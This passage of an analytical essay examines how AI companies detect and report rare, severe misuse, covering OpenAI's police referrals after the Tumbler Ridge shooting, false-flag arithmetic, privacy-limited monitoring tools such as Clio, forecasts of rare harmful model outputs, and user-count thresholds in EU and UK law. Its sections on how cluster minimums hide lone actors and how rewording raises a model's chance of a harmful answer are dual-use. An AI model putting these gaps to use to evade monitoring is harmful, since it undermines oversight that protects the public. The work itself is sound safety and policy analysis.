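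Without a baseline, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is a rise. Even a clear rise would be as ambiguous as a rise in child-abuse reports, and looser criteria could also have caused it. Without outcomes, we can't tell good referrals from bad ones. Two companies could each report 200 referrals even if police found a weapon or a written plan in 100 of the first company's cases and only two of the second's. The count also leaves out everyone a company decided not to refer, so a figure for the second quarter of 2025 would not have included the Tumbler Ridge account.

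Some of the outcomes would be hard to interpret even if OpenAI published them. When police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or frightened someone who was never going to attack. Arrests are a slightly better sign of a real threat, but an arrest based only on the chat mostly shows that the police read it the same way as OpenAI's reviewers. Independent evidence, such as a gun, a map or a purchase, would be more informative.

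OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a disputed arrest in Brazil. According to Rijo's summary of the Brazilian story, the authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

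If those dates are right, police detained him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and it can't be one of the 200. The referral is also a weak example of success while the facts are in dispute. The farmer may have been a danger to his son, and the referral may have saved the boy's life. But without the chatbot's missing replies, investigators can't check whether a message that looks like a plan was the next line of a story the chatbot was helping to write, or an answer to one of the chatbot's questions.

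### One real plan in about 1,100 flags

Suppose that ChatGPT has exactly one billion users and that 100 of them are planning an attack. A very good detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the others. The share of flags that are real is

(planners × detection rate) / (planners × detection rate + others × false-flag rate)

The top of the fraction is the 90 real plans the detector flags. It also wrongly flags 0.01% of the almost one billion other users, or about 100,000 people, so only about 1 flag in 1,100 is real. The false flags dominate because there are ten million innocent users for every planner. For half of the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 innocent user in 11 million.

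Human reviewers can greatly improve these odds. Suppose they recognise 80% of the real plans and wrongly pass on 1% of the rest. They would then send 72 real cases and about 1,000 false ones to the investigators, or 1 real case in 15. At fifteen minutes each, the first readings would take about 25,000 hours, or a week's work for more than 600 people. The process would still miss 28 of the 100 planners, ten at the software stage and eighteen at human review.

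This example helps explain how a careful company can read a message from a future killer and set it aside. Its reviewers will have seen hundreds of similar messages from people who never hurt anyone. The example doesn't excuse the decision in the Tumbler Ridge case, because several employees had picked out that account as unusually worrying. A case that has alarmed several trained readers is much more likely to be a real threat than a raw flag is, so calculations about raw flags don't apply to it.

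Lowering the software's threshold would catch more planners, but each additional one would require reviewing more false flags. Suppose a lower setting catches 95 of the 100 planners and wrongly flags 1 innocent user in 1,000. It finds five more plans and adds about 900,000 false flags, or 180,000 for each extra plan. At fifteen minutes per flag, reviewers would spend 45,000 hours for each extra plan. If they cost $50 an hour, the company would pay about $2.25 million per extra plan, which many people would consider a fair price for a good chance of stopping a murder. A large AI company could afford it, so the shortage of reviewers is partly a budget choice. The stronger objection to the lower setting is that strangers would read the private conversations of 900,000 more innocent people.

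### A million people in a week

Far more people talk to chatbots about harming themselves. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The table converts them into numbers of people for that audience and for one billion weekly users, assuming the shares have stayed the same.

| Sign in a user's conversations that week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of one billion |
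|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |

A share of 0.15% would be negligible for many purposes. It is about one user in 670, and at that rate a secondary school with 1,300 pupils would have two such pupils. The total is very large only because ChatGPT has so many users. Both figures are correct, but a company that gives only the percentage makes the problem sound small, and a headline that gives only the total makes it sound as though ChatGPT had caused a million crises.

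The estimates don't show what ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been suicidal without it, and some may have written to it because they had nobody else to tell. The estimates also don't show how many will attempt suicide, or whether the same people appear every week. The share of users affected over a year is 0.15% if they are always the same people and 7.8% if they are entirely different people each week. The two rows can't be added together, since one person may be in both. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the results.

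At this scale, a triage team can't solve the problem by reading conversations. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 1.2 million users would take 300,000 hours, or a week's work for 7,500 people, and the queue would fill up again the following week. Most of the response has to come from the chatbot while the person is still talking to it. The weekly share can help managers decide how much to invest in better replies but, like any prevalence figure, it doesn't identify which users are in danger right now.

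False alarms are also a much smaller problem here than with planned attacks. Take the same detector as before, which catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users. Among one billion users, it would correctly flag 1.35 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flag about 100,000, so roughly 13 flags in 14 would be right. For attacks, only 1 in 1,100 was. The detector has the same error rates in both examples, and the whole difference comes from how common the signs are. (A correct flag here means only that the conversation contains the signs, which is a much easier test than whether someone will act on them.)

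OpenAI treats threats of self-harm and threats of violence differently. Gizmodo reported that the company trains ChatGPT to respond to users who write that they want to hurt themselves by acknowledging their feelings and steering them towards help, while plans to hurt others go to human reviewers and possibly to the police. OpenAI's 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. Someone who threatens only himself may also need a friend or a doctor much more than a police officer.

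Companies have options between doing nothing and calling the police. If a parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, OpenAI may notify the parent when software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in the teenager, and it shares only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. In April 2026, it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive such notices. Constantin reported that since July, parents have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Alerting a parent is less drastic than a referral to the police, so a company can reasonably do it on weaker evidence, but it can still do harm if the child is afraid of that parent.

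### The case against calling the police more often

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that Tumbler Ridge is a poor reason to lower the threshold for reporting users. A rule that makes companies report what people write in private encourages those companies to watch their users more closely. If the threshold is too low, some users could face police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that such a rule would stay limited to chatbots. Technology companies handle almost everything people write, including emails, text messages and documents in online storage, and the same reasoning would apply to all of it. He accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but he thinks we should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them.

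His worry about surveillance seems right, although OpenAI was already scanning the conversations and its staff had already discussed this one. A referral would have further intruded on only one person, whom trained reviewers considered dangerous. Privacy suffers much more when a company lowers the threshold at which its software flags users, because the company then reads many more people's messages. That threshold is easy to confuse with the one for referrals, but a company could report more of the cases that already alarm its reviewers without flagging more users.

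OpenAI has also objected that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Edelson, the plaintiffs' law firm, reports this objection in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* and doesn't find it persuasive. But the objection has some weight even against eight deaths, because the company has to choose a rule for everyone who writes such messages, and most of them will never hurt anybody. For some, a police visit could be far worse than distressing, particularly if they are mentally ill or live somewhere with violent or corrupt police.

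People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they believe it reports them. Suppose that fear of the police made 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week keep their thoughts to themselves. Then 12,000 people a week would no longer see a crisis line number or a suggestion to talk to a friend. OpenAI's different treatment of self-harm would not help people who didn't know about it or trust it. The harm would depend on how good the chatbot's answers are, and some people might be better off not confiding in a chatbot that tends to feed delusions. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, which could easily be larger than the direct harm from wrongful referrals.

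정 explains that South Korea has no statute requiring private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime. A company that hands over conversations voluntarily may have to show that it met the privacy law's exception for urgent threats to life. Companies therefore risk accusations of negligence if they stay silent and of violating privacy if they report. He also points to a paradox in the lawsuits: a company that looks for danger may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. If courts took this too far, the easiest defence would be to stop looking, which would be worse for everyone except the company. He proposes settling in advance who decides and on what criteria, and keeping a record that nobody can alter afterwards.

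### Evidence for a lower threshold

As a rough calculation, suppose stopping an attack is worth 1,000 times as much as avoiding a needless police visit. A referral then does more good than harm, on average, if the chance that the plan is real is above about 1 in 1,000. In the invented example, the chance for cases that passed human review was 1 in 15, well above that threshold.

But police can't stop every attack they hear about. If they stop only a tenth of the real plans, the bar for referral rises to about 1 in 100. If every needless referral also led to two months in jail, and we count that as 50 times as bad as a police visit, the bar rises to 1 in 3 and the 1-in-15 cases no longer meet it. So people who agree about the value of a life can still disagree widely about when to call the police, because they expect the police to do different things.

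The most useful evidence would come from cases just below the current threshold. If OpenAI reassessed a year of flagged messages, as Solomon asked, it could count how many cases it would now refer. Independent researchers could then check with the police how many of those users had gone on to hurt someone. If one in 50 had, the old threshold was almost certainly too high. If none in 5,000 had, Tumbler Ridge was probably a terrible exception of a kind that a slightly lower threshold would rarely catch. The check would intrude on the privacy of people who had done nothing, so it would need strict limits on who saw the names.

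OpenAI's change of criteria provides a second source of evidence. Some of its recent referrals would not have met the old rule, and their results are a better guide to whether to refer more people than the average for all referrals. Suppose the looser rule added 80 of 200 referrals, and police found independent evidence of a plan in 60 of the 200, or 30%. If 59 of those 60 would also have met the old rule, only one of the 80 added referrals uncovered a plan. Loosening the rule further would probably add referrals that uncover plans even less often.

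Supporters of a lower threshold would also need to show that it doesn't cause too much harm of its own, by counting wrongful detentions and asking people in distress whether they have stopped talking to chatbots, especially after a widely reported arrest. It would also help to know how long police take to act on a referral, because a report left unread for a month is no more useful than banning the user.

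Little of this evidence is public yet. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo found no commitment to publish account bans or referrals by country. The families who sued in April want a court to impose mandatory rules for police referral, according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). A judge who granted that request would have to set a threshold for referral, and would need much the same evidence to set it well.

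## Why samples and averages miss rare, severe harm

A reviewer has to see a conversation before she can decide whether to call the police about it. Random samples, which platforms use to estimate prevalence, will almost never include the rarest cases, and they are also a poor way to learn how many such cases there are.

### What an empty sample rules out

Suppose people have a billion conversations with a chatbot each day, and in 100 of them someone is making real progress towards killing people. If the company checks a random sample of 100,000 conversations a day, it will find one of the dangerous ones about every hundred days on average.

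A sample with no dangerous conversations still puts an upper limit on how common they are. If a share p of all conversations is dangerous, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a company that finds none can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For a sample of 100,000, the limit is 0.003%, which at a billion conversations a day still allows for 30,000 dangerous ones daily.

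| Dangerous conversations a day | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |

The number of dangerous conversations could therefore rise tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 a day, and nine in ten samples would still contain none. A sample that did contain one would also be misleading. If the true number were 100 a day, finding one case in a sample of 100,000 would give an estimate of 10,000 a day, which is a hundred times too high.

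Meta's enforcement reports show the same problem with real data. For subjects such as terrorism, they have often given only an upper limit on prevalence, because people view so little of this material that the samples contain too few violations for a precise estimate. The limit has typically been 0.05% of views. By the rule of three, a platform could state that limit after checking 6,000 views and finding no violations. On a service with 100 billion views a day, the limit would allow for up to 50 million views of terrorist content a day, so it is weak evidence that the problem is small.

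A bigger sample would help, but to have a 95% chance of catching even one of the 100 dangerous conversations, the company would have to check 30 million a day. That is too many for people to read, but software can do it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses language models to summarise and group conversations, at an estimated cost of about $49 per 100,000. At that price, 30 million conversations would cost about $15,000 a day, and the full billion about half a million dollars.

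The harder problem is accuracy, since false flags would far outnumber real cases. The company could subtract the false flags it expects, but if the model wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, a 0.1% error in the company's estimate of that rate would be as large as the rate of real cases.

### Estimating a rate and finding cases

Pinterest samples risky-looking items more often, which finds 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. In the invented example, even an elevenfold gain would raise the expected number of dangerous conversations in a day's sample only from 0.01 to 0.11. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that daily estimates for very rare categories still have wide ranges, and suggest adding labels or pooling a week's data. Pooling a week's data would raise the expected number to 0.77, so the company would still find no dangerous conversations in almost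 half of all weeks.

These samples are designed to estimate a rate. To find individual cases, a company needs targeted detection, in which software checks every conversation for particular signs and passes the most suspicious ones to human reviewers. A good detector might find 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations, though the reviewers would also have to check its false alarms.

The number of cases a detector finds, like a count of reports or referrals, depends on how hard the company looked, so it is not an estimate of how many cases exist. It also doesn't show how many cases the detector missed, and estimating that would require an enormous random sample of unflagged conversations.

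A method that ecologists use to count fish can help estimate how many cases go undetected. Suppose a company runs two detectors that look for different signs. One finds 60 real cases, the other finds 50, and 30 cases appear on both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's cases, so it probably finds about half of all cases, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the two lists contain 80 cases, so about 20 are missing. This works only if the detectors' mistakes are independent. If both rely on violent language, they will both miss people who plan violence without using such language, and the estimate will be too low.

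### When a few cases do most of the harm

Missing a few cases can matter a lot when some cases do far more harm than others. Suppose a company records 10,000 incidents, of which 9,990 cause one unit of harm each and ten cause 10,000 units each, for a total of 109,990 units. If the company handles all the small incidents perfectly but misses the ten large ones, it has dealt with 99.9% of the incidents but only about 9% of the harm.

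Sample averages are also unreliable here. The true average harm is about 11 per incident, but no random sample of 100 incidents can have an average near that. Such a sample has a 90% chance of containing none of the large incidents, which makes its average exactly 1. If it contains one of them, its average is about 101.

Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed because rare, extreme values make up much of the total. People's heights are different, since the tallest person in a crowd of a thousand adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

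*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, 2007) found that, among attacks worldwide since 1968, the number with at least x deaths falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^1.4 for large enough x. Raising the death threshold tenfold therefore makes attacks only about 25 times as rare. If the pattern holds exactly, the deadliest 1% of the attacks it covers account for about 27% of the deaths.

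Data breaches may be even more uneven. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a breach. At that exponent, a breach ten times as large is only about five times as rare, so the largest breaches contain most of the lost records. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that breach sizes fit a log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail but is still very skewed. Financial losses are also skewed. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) found that the typical incident cost less than $200,000, while the average cost was in the millions.

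This evidence probably carries over to AI misuse that ends in an attack or a break-in, since the weapons and networks involved are much the same. But it is indirect, because the studies cover actual events, while most conversations in a triage queue will never lead to one, and there is no comparable public record of losses from AI misuse. AI could also change the shape of the distribution. If it mainly helped beginners commit small frauds, small cases would account for more of the total harm. If it helped someone make a biological weapon, that single case could exceed all the others combined.

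Some harms in the queue are not heavy-tailed in this way. A suicide is usually one death, and a fake nude usually has one victim, so the number of cases is a much better guide to total harm. A team that handles 99.9% of these cases has dealt with nearly all of the problem, but the percentage of cases handled is close to useless as a measure of success for attacks and intrusions.

### Clusters with a minimum number of users

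Detectors find only what they were built to find. Anthropic built Clio partly to discover problems that nobody had anticipated, without having staff read people's conversations. A language model summarises each conversation in a sample, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and a short description. Analysts can browse the clusters from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

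When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the minimums. If the minimum were 50 accounts, analysts would see a harmless request that 50 people made once each, but not an attack that one person planned over 500 conversations. The minimum is a kind of reach threshold, except that it counts the people who ask for something instead of the people who see it. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform had one Claude account, so any minimum above one would have hidden his work.

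Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds only patterns that many conversations share, so it can miss a single case of misuse, however extreme.

Removing the minimum would only partly solve the problem. The clustering method puts every conversation into some cluster, so a unique one joins whichever conversations it most resembles. To title a cluster, the model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from it, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It is instructed to write a title that reflects most of the cluster, not just one or two summaries. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, a single dangerous one has a 5% chance of being among the 50, and even then a model following its instructions would leave it out of the title.

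Averaging can also hide rare, severe harm. Clio can score each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is, and in a test on 200 conversations its scores agreed fairly well with people's. To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. This helped find common errors, such as failing to flag translations of sexually explicit material and wrongly flagging the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. But a cluster with 99 conversations that score 1 and one that scores 5 has an average of 1.04, which looks safe. A safety team that sorted individual conversations by score would see the dangerous one first.

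Anthropic applies different rules when it uses Clio, its tool for grouping similar conversations into clusters, for safety work. It removes the minimum cluster size and lets a small number of authorised staff see the results and trace clusters back to individual accounts. In one case, they found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. Clio is well suited to finding this kind of abuse, which a reviewer reading one conversation at a time could easily miss. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because spammers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

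Privacy is a good reason for the minimums in research. Anthropic explains that low-frequency topics "might be specific to individuals", so a description of a rare conversation could reveal who had it. If only one person in a village has asked about going bankrupt after a particular kind of business failed, neighbours may be able to identify that person without a name. In a check of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the original text and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the cluster descriptions that analysts see.

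Better engineering can't fully remove this conflict. *Urania* (2025) proposes a differentially private system that outputs only keywords shared by several conversations. In its standard form, differential privacy means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If the system had a 0.1% chance of reporting a bomb plot when nobody was planning one, adding one record of a real plot could raise that chance to at most about 0.27%. A system that protects every individual this well therefore can't reliably expose a dangerous one. Separate rules for research and safety seem sensible, provided nobody mistakes the research results for a safety check.

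Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company let three outside groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only aggregate results. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), written by one of the groups, notes that the researchers could not examine what happened within individual conversations.

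Minimum cluster sizes may hide more rare cases in future studies. An appendix to *Enabling independent research* says that Anthropic drops clusters that are too small or merges them with others, and that it plans to raise the minimums "substantially". Anthropic decided to raise them after outside testers worked out that one cluster came from users of a popular open-source project. The testers couldn't identify any of the users, but a higher minimum would make such links harder to find.

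A minimum cluster size also weakens the rule of three. If researchers could see every conversation in a sample of 250,000 and found none of a certain kind, the true rate would probably be below 12,000 in a billion. But if a cluster needs at least 50 conversations to appear, the sample could contain 49 of that kind without showing one. The true rate could then be as high as about 250,000 in a billion, roughly twenty times the first limit. Anthropic advises researchers not to use clusters to measure how common a harm is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and partly because the cluster descriptions tend to overstate problems.

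### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Companies can also look for rare failures before they release a model. They usually test it on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the released model may answer billions. If it does something harmful once in a million answers, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but at a billion answers a day it will happen about 1,000 times daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests.

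A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time. It might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues use this variation to define a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. This measure is more informative than a single refusal because it separates queries that nearly work from those that almost never will.

To make a forecast, they estimate this probability for every query in the test, take the ten highest values and fit a curve to them:

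−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, and C and k come from the test data. Suppose the worst query in 100 works once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries. In base-10 logarithms, the left side of the formula falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Reducing it by another quarter gives 2.25, so the worst query in 10,000 should work about once in 180 tries. After one more such reduction, the worst in 100,000 should work about once in 50 tries. The company can estimate this without running the extra 99,000 queries.

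Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with queries asking for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the share was 72%. A simpler forecast, based on the whole range of queries instead of the worst ten, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. This is further evidence that extreme cases are hard to predict from typical ones.

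A factor of ten still leaves a lot of uncertainty, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The largest forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when something fails. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, so they missed outputs that gave the same information in different words.

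In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address this last problem by estimating the chance of any harmful answer. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives such answers more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts for a thousandth as much. Pinterest's reweighting uses the same principle. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, and can estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

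Their results also show that a single test can mislead. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Wording also mattered. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, a simple rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, so a forecast that relies on one phrasing of each request could be wrong by a factor of millions.

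Angell and colleagues tested only fairly small models, using single questions and no extended reasoning. Their method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which a company has for its own models but outside auditors usually don't. They found that estimates from 30% of their queries were good predictors of the worst cases among the other 70%, but that is a much smaller extrapolation than the hundredfold one Jones and colleagues attempted.

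Researchers also have to decide which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can lead auditors to investigate a false alarm. It proposes a scoring method that lets the user penalise one kind of error more than the other. For a fault that could help someone make a biological weapon, a company should probably accept many false alarms to avoid one serious underestimate.

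These forecasts can help a company decide which faults to fix before release, but they can't identify the users who will exploit those faults. They also leave out misuse that relies on ordinary answers. The scammers who posed as law firms mostly needed translations, and a model that gave no harmful answers in testing could still have translated their messages.

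## Laws that use audience size to decide who must monitor and report

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for rare, severe cases and whom to tell about them, but recent laws limit that choice. Each law needs a trigger, a test that determines which companies have extra duties or which events they must report. An audience trigger depends on how many people use a service, a capability trigger on how powerful an AI model is, and a severity trigger on how much harm has occurred.

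The table shows how the main laws select companies.

| Law | What it measures | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | audience | at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 1 | audience and features | over 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content, or over 7 million if users can also forward or share posts |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | capability, and sometimes reach | presumed above 10^25 calculations in training, though the European Commission can designate smaller models |
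| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | capability and revenue | over 10^26 calculations in training, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate a service as a "very large" platform or search engine once it reaches 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess and reduce the risks its service creates for minors, mental health, elections and public security, among other things.

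On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, when the European Commission designated it as a search engine. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox that day, bringing the total to 28 services (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). The three companies have until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

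Audience size is a reasonable basis for deciding which companies must monitor and report, though a poor one for deciding which conversations they should review. If one user in ten million is planning an attack, a service with 159 million users has about 16 of them, while a service with 100,000 users most likely has none. Once covered, a company must look for severe risks as well as common ones, so a legal threshold based on audience size need not lead the company to triage incidents the same way.

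But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159 million figure covers only users of ChatGPT's search function, not all ChatGPT users. They expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service. An important one is how far the duties extend to conversations that involve no search. Britain also lists ChatGPT's search function as a large search service, but Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* says the listing is not a finding that the extra duties cover the whole chatbot. A user who discusses a shooting for a month without searching the web may therefore be using a part of the service that the size rule doesn't cover.

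### Reach in the EU AI Act

An AI model can be dangerous with few users, so the AI Act's definition of systemic risk starts with capability. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

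The word "or" means that a model doesn't need a large audience to pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, however many customers it has. The number of calculations is itself only a proxy for capability, but a company knows that number before it releases the model, when there are no users to count.

The Commission also considers reach when deciding whether to designate a model below that level. Its criteria include the number of registered end users, and it presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Suppose a fairly small general-purpose model is unusually good at designing viruses, and its developer sells it to 30 laboratories. The Commission could designate the model for its capabilities, but neither of the criteria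 based on users would support doing so.

### A forum too small for the UK's categories

The Online Safety Act imposes extra duties on three categories of service, each with a minimum number of UK users. A user-to-user service, where people see what other users post, falls into Category 1 if it passes a user threshold and has a content recommender system. The regulations define such systems broadly as algorithms that affect how users come across one another's posts. Category 2A covers search engines with more than 7 million monthly users. Category 2B covers user-to-user services that have more than 3 million monthly users and offer private direct messages.

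Ofcom published the first register in July 2026. It lists 11 services in Category 1, including TikTok, X and YouTube, and 24 in Category 2B. When ministers set the threshold for Category 2B, the law required them to consider how user numbers and features affect the risk of harm to individuals. The resulting list includes Uber Eats, the fitness tracker Strava and the parenting forum Mumsnet, but not a suicide forum that campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK.

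A service with 10,000 UK users has to do 300 times as much harm per user to match the total harm done by one with 3 million. That would be unusual for a shop or a game, but quite possible for a forum where people in despair find instructions for killing themselves.

The technology secretary raised this problem in March 2024, objecting that Ofcom's proposed thresholds would probably cover Amazon but not Pornhub, and that "small but risky services are not covered". Officials replied that Category 1 was meant for services with a significant influence on public discourse, and that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and the protection of children. She came to agree with Ofcom's advice, and her successor accepted it that September after asking for further advice about suicide forums. The exchanges appear in Johnson (2025), the High Court judgment in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary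 of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

Ministers could have avoided setting a minimum audience, because the Act requires at least one condition about user numbers or functionality, and they could have used functionality alone. But for Category 1 the Act also required them to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads, and a small forum ranks low on that test however dangerous its posts are.

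Leaving the forum out of Category 1 probably mattered less than it seems. The extra duties include publishing transparency reports, letting users filter out people who haven't verified their identity, and enforcing the service's own terms. These would hardly have deterred the forum's provider, who had pinned or reposted many of the guides to suicide methods.

### What Ofcom did about the forum

Every service within the Act's scope has duties about illegal content, whatever its size. Ofcom says in its *FAQs* (2026) that it can't put a small service on the register but can still take enforcement action against it. Its first investigation of a service under the Act, *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), began on 9 April 2025, about three weeks after the illegal content duties took effect.

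Ofcom found that the Act applied because people in the UK could use the forum and its content presented "a material risk of significant harm" to them. This test doesn't depend on the number of users. Ofcom therefore seems to have prioritized enforcement largely by severity, although the same Act uses audience size for the register.

The investigation then took more than a year. In July 2025 the forum began blocking visitors with UK internet addresses, but its landing page promoted ways around the block until Ofcom objected. In November the charity Samaritans found a copy of the site that people in the UK could open directly. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 for "serious and deliberate" breaches (Ofcom, 2026). Registered users in the UK could still log in then.

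The provider closed that route after the fine. On 20 July, Ofcom (2026) said that the vast majority of UK users could no longer reach the forum without a VPN, which hides a user's location, and that it had no further legal routes. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site only if it shows that the site is both dangerous and still breaking the law. The US-based provider had missed the June deadline for paying the fine, and Ofcom had begun work to recover the money.

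Campaigners condemned the July decision (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*). The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, had already accused Ofcom of "failing to take the necessary steps" against the forum, according to Computer Weekly. Ofcom and the government are considering stronger blocking powers, which would help more in this case than a lower user threshold. Ofcom had found the forum and given it priority, but the main obstacle was that it had few ways to compel a foreign provider.

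Ofcom has pursued other services that are not on the register. The operators of two, the message board 4chan and the forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026).

### An encyclopedia large enough to worry

Wikipedia had the opposite problem. About 26 million people in the UK use it each month, well above the 7 million threshold, and the definition of a recommender system was broad enough that it might cover a tool volunteers use to check new articles and find poor-quality pages. Hardly any ordinary readers see this tool.

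The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in court. It said that Category 1 status could force it to let users screen out edits by unverified contributors, which would be unworkable when many people write each article. To avoid Category 1 status, it might have to block about 73% of its UK readers, reducing their number from 26 million to 7 million.

The government did not dispute the evidence that Wikipedia was low-risk. In 2024 the foundation received 664 requests to take down material from all its projects and had to comply with four, while TikTok received 375,899 reports of illegal content and removed 63,723 items. The comparison somewhat favors Wikipedia, because its volunteers remove most bad content before anyone asks the foundation to. But their speed is also a reason to think the site is safe, since one study found a median time to removal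 of 61 seconds.

The foundation also objected to counting every monthly user equally. People in the UK spend about 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia, compared with 32 hours each on the sites of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Johnson was not persuaded that the regulations should have taken this into account, because he had seen no clear evidence of how time spent on a site affects the spread of its content, and officials had found that a related measure would be very hard to apply.

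Officials had considered several ways to exclude Wikipedia, such as exempting charities or covering only recommender systems that were integral to a service. They worried that any change made without more research would create loopholes for companies that ought to be included. Ofcom knew little about how recommender systems worked on different services, and it apparently lacked the legal power to research this further until the first regulations took effect.

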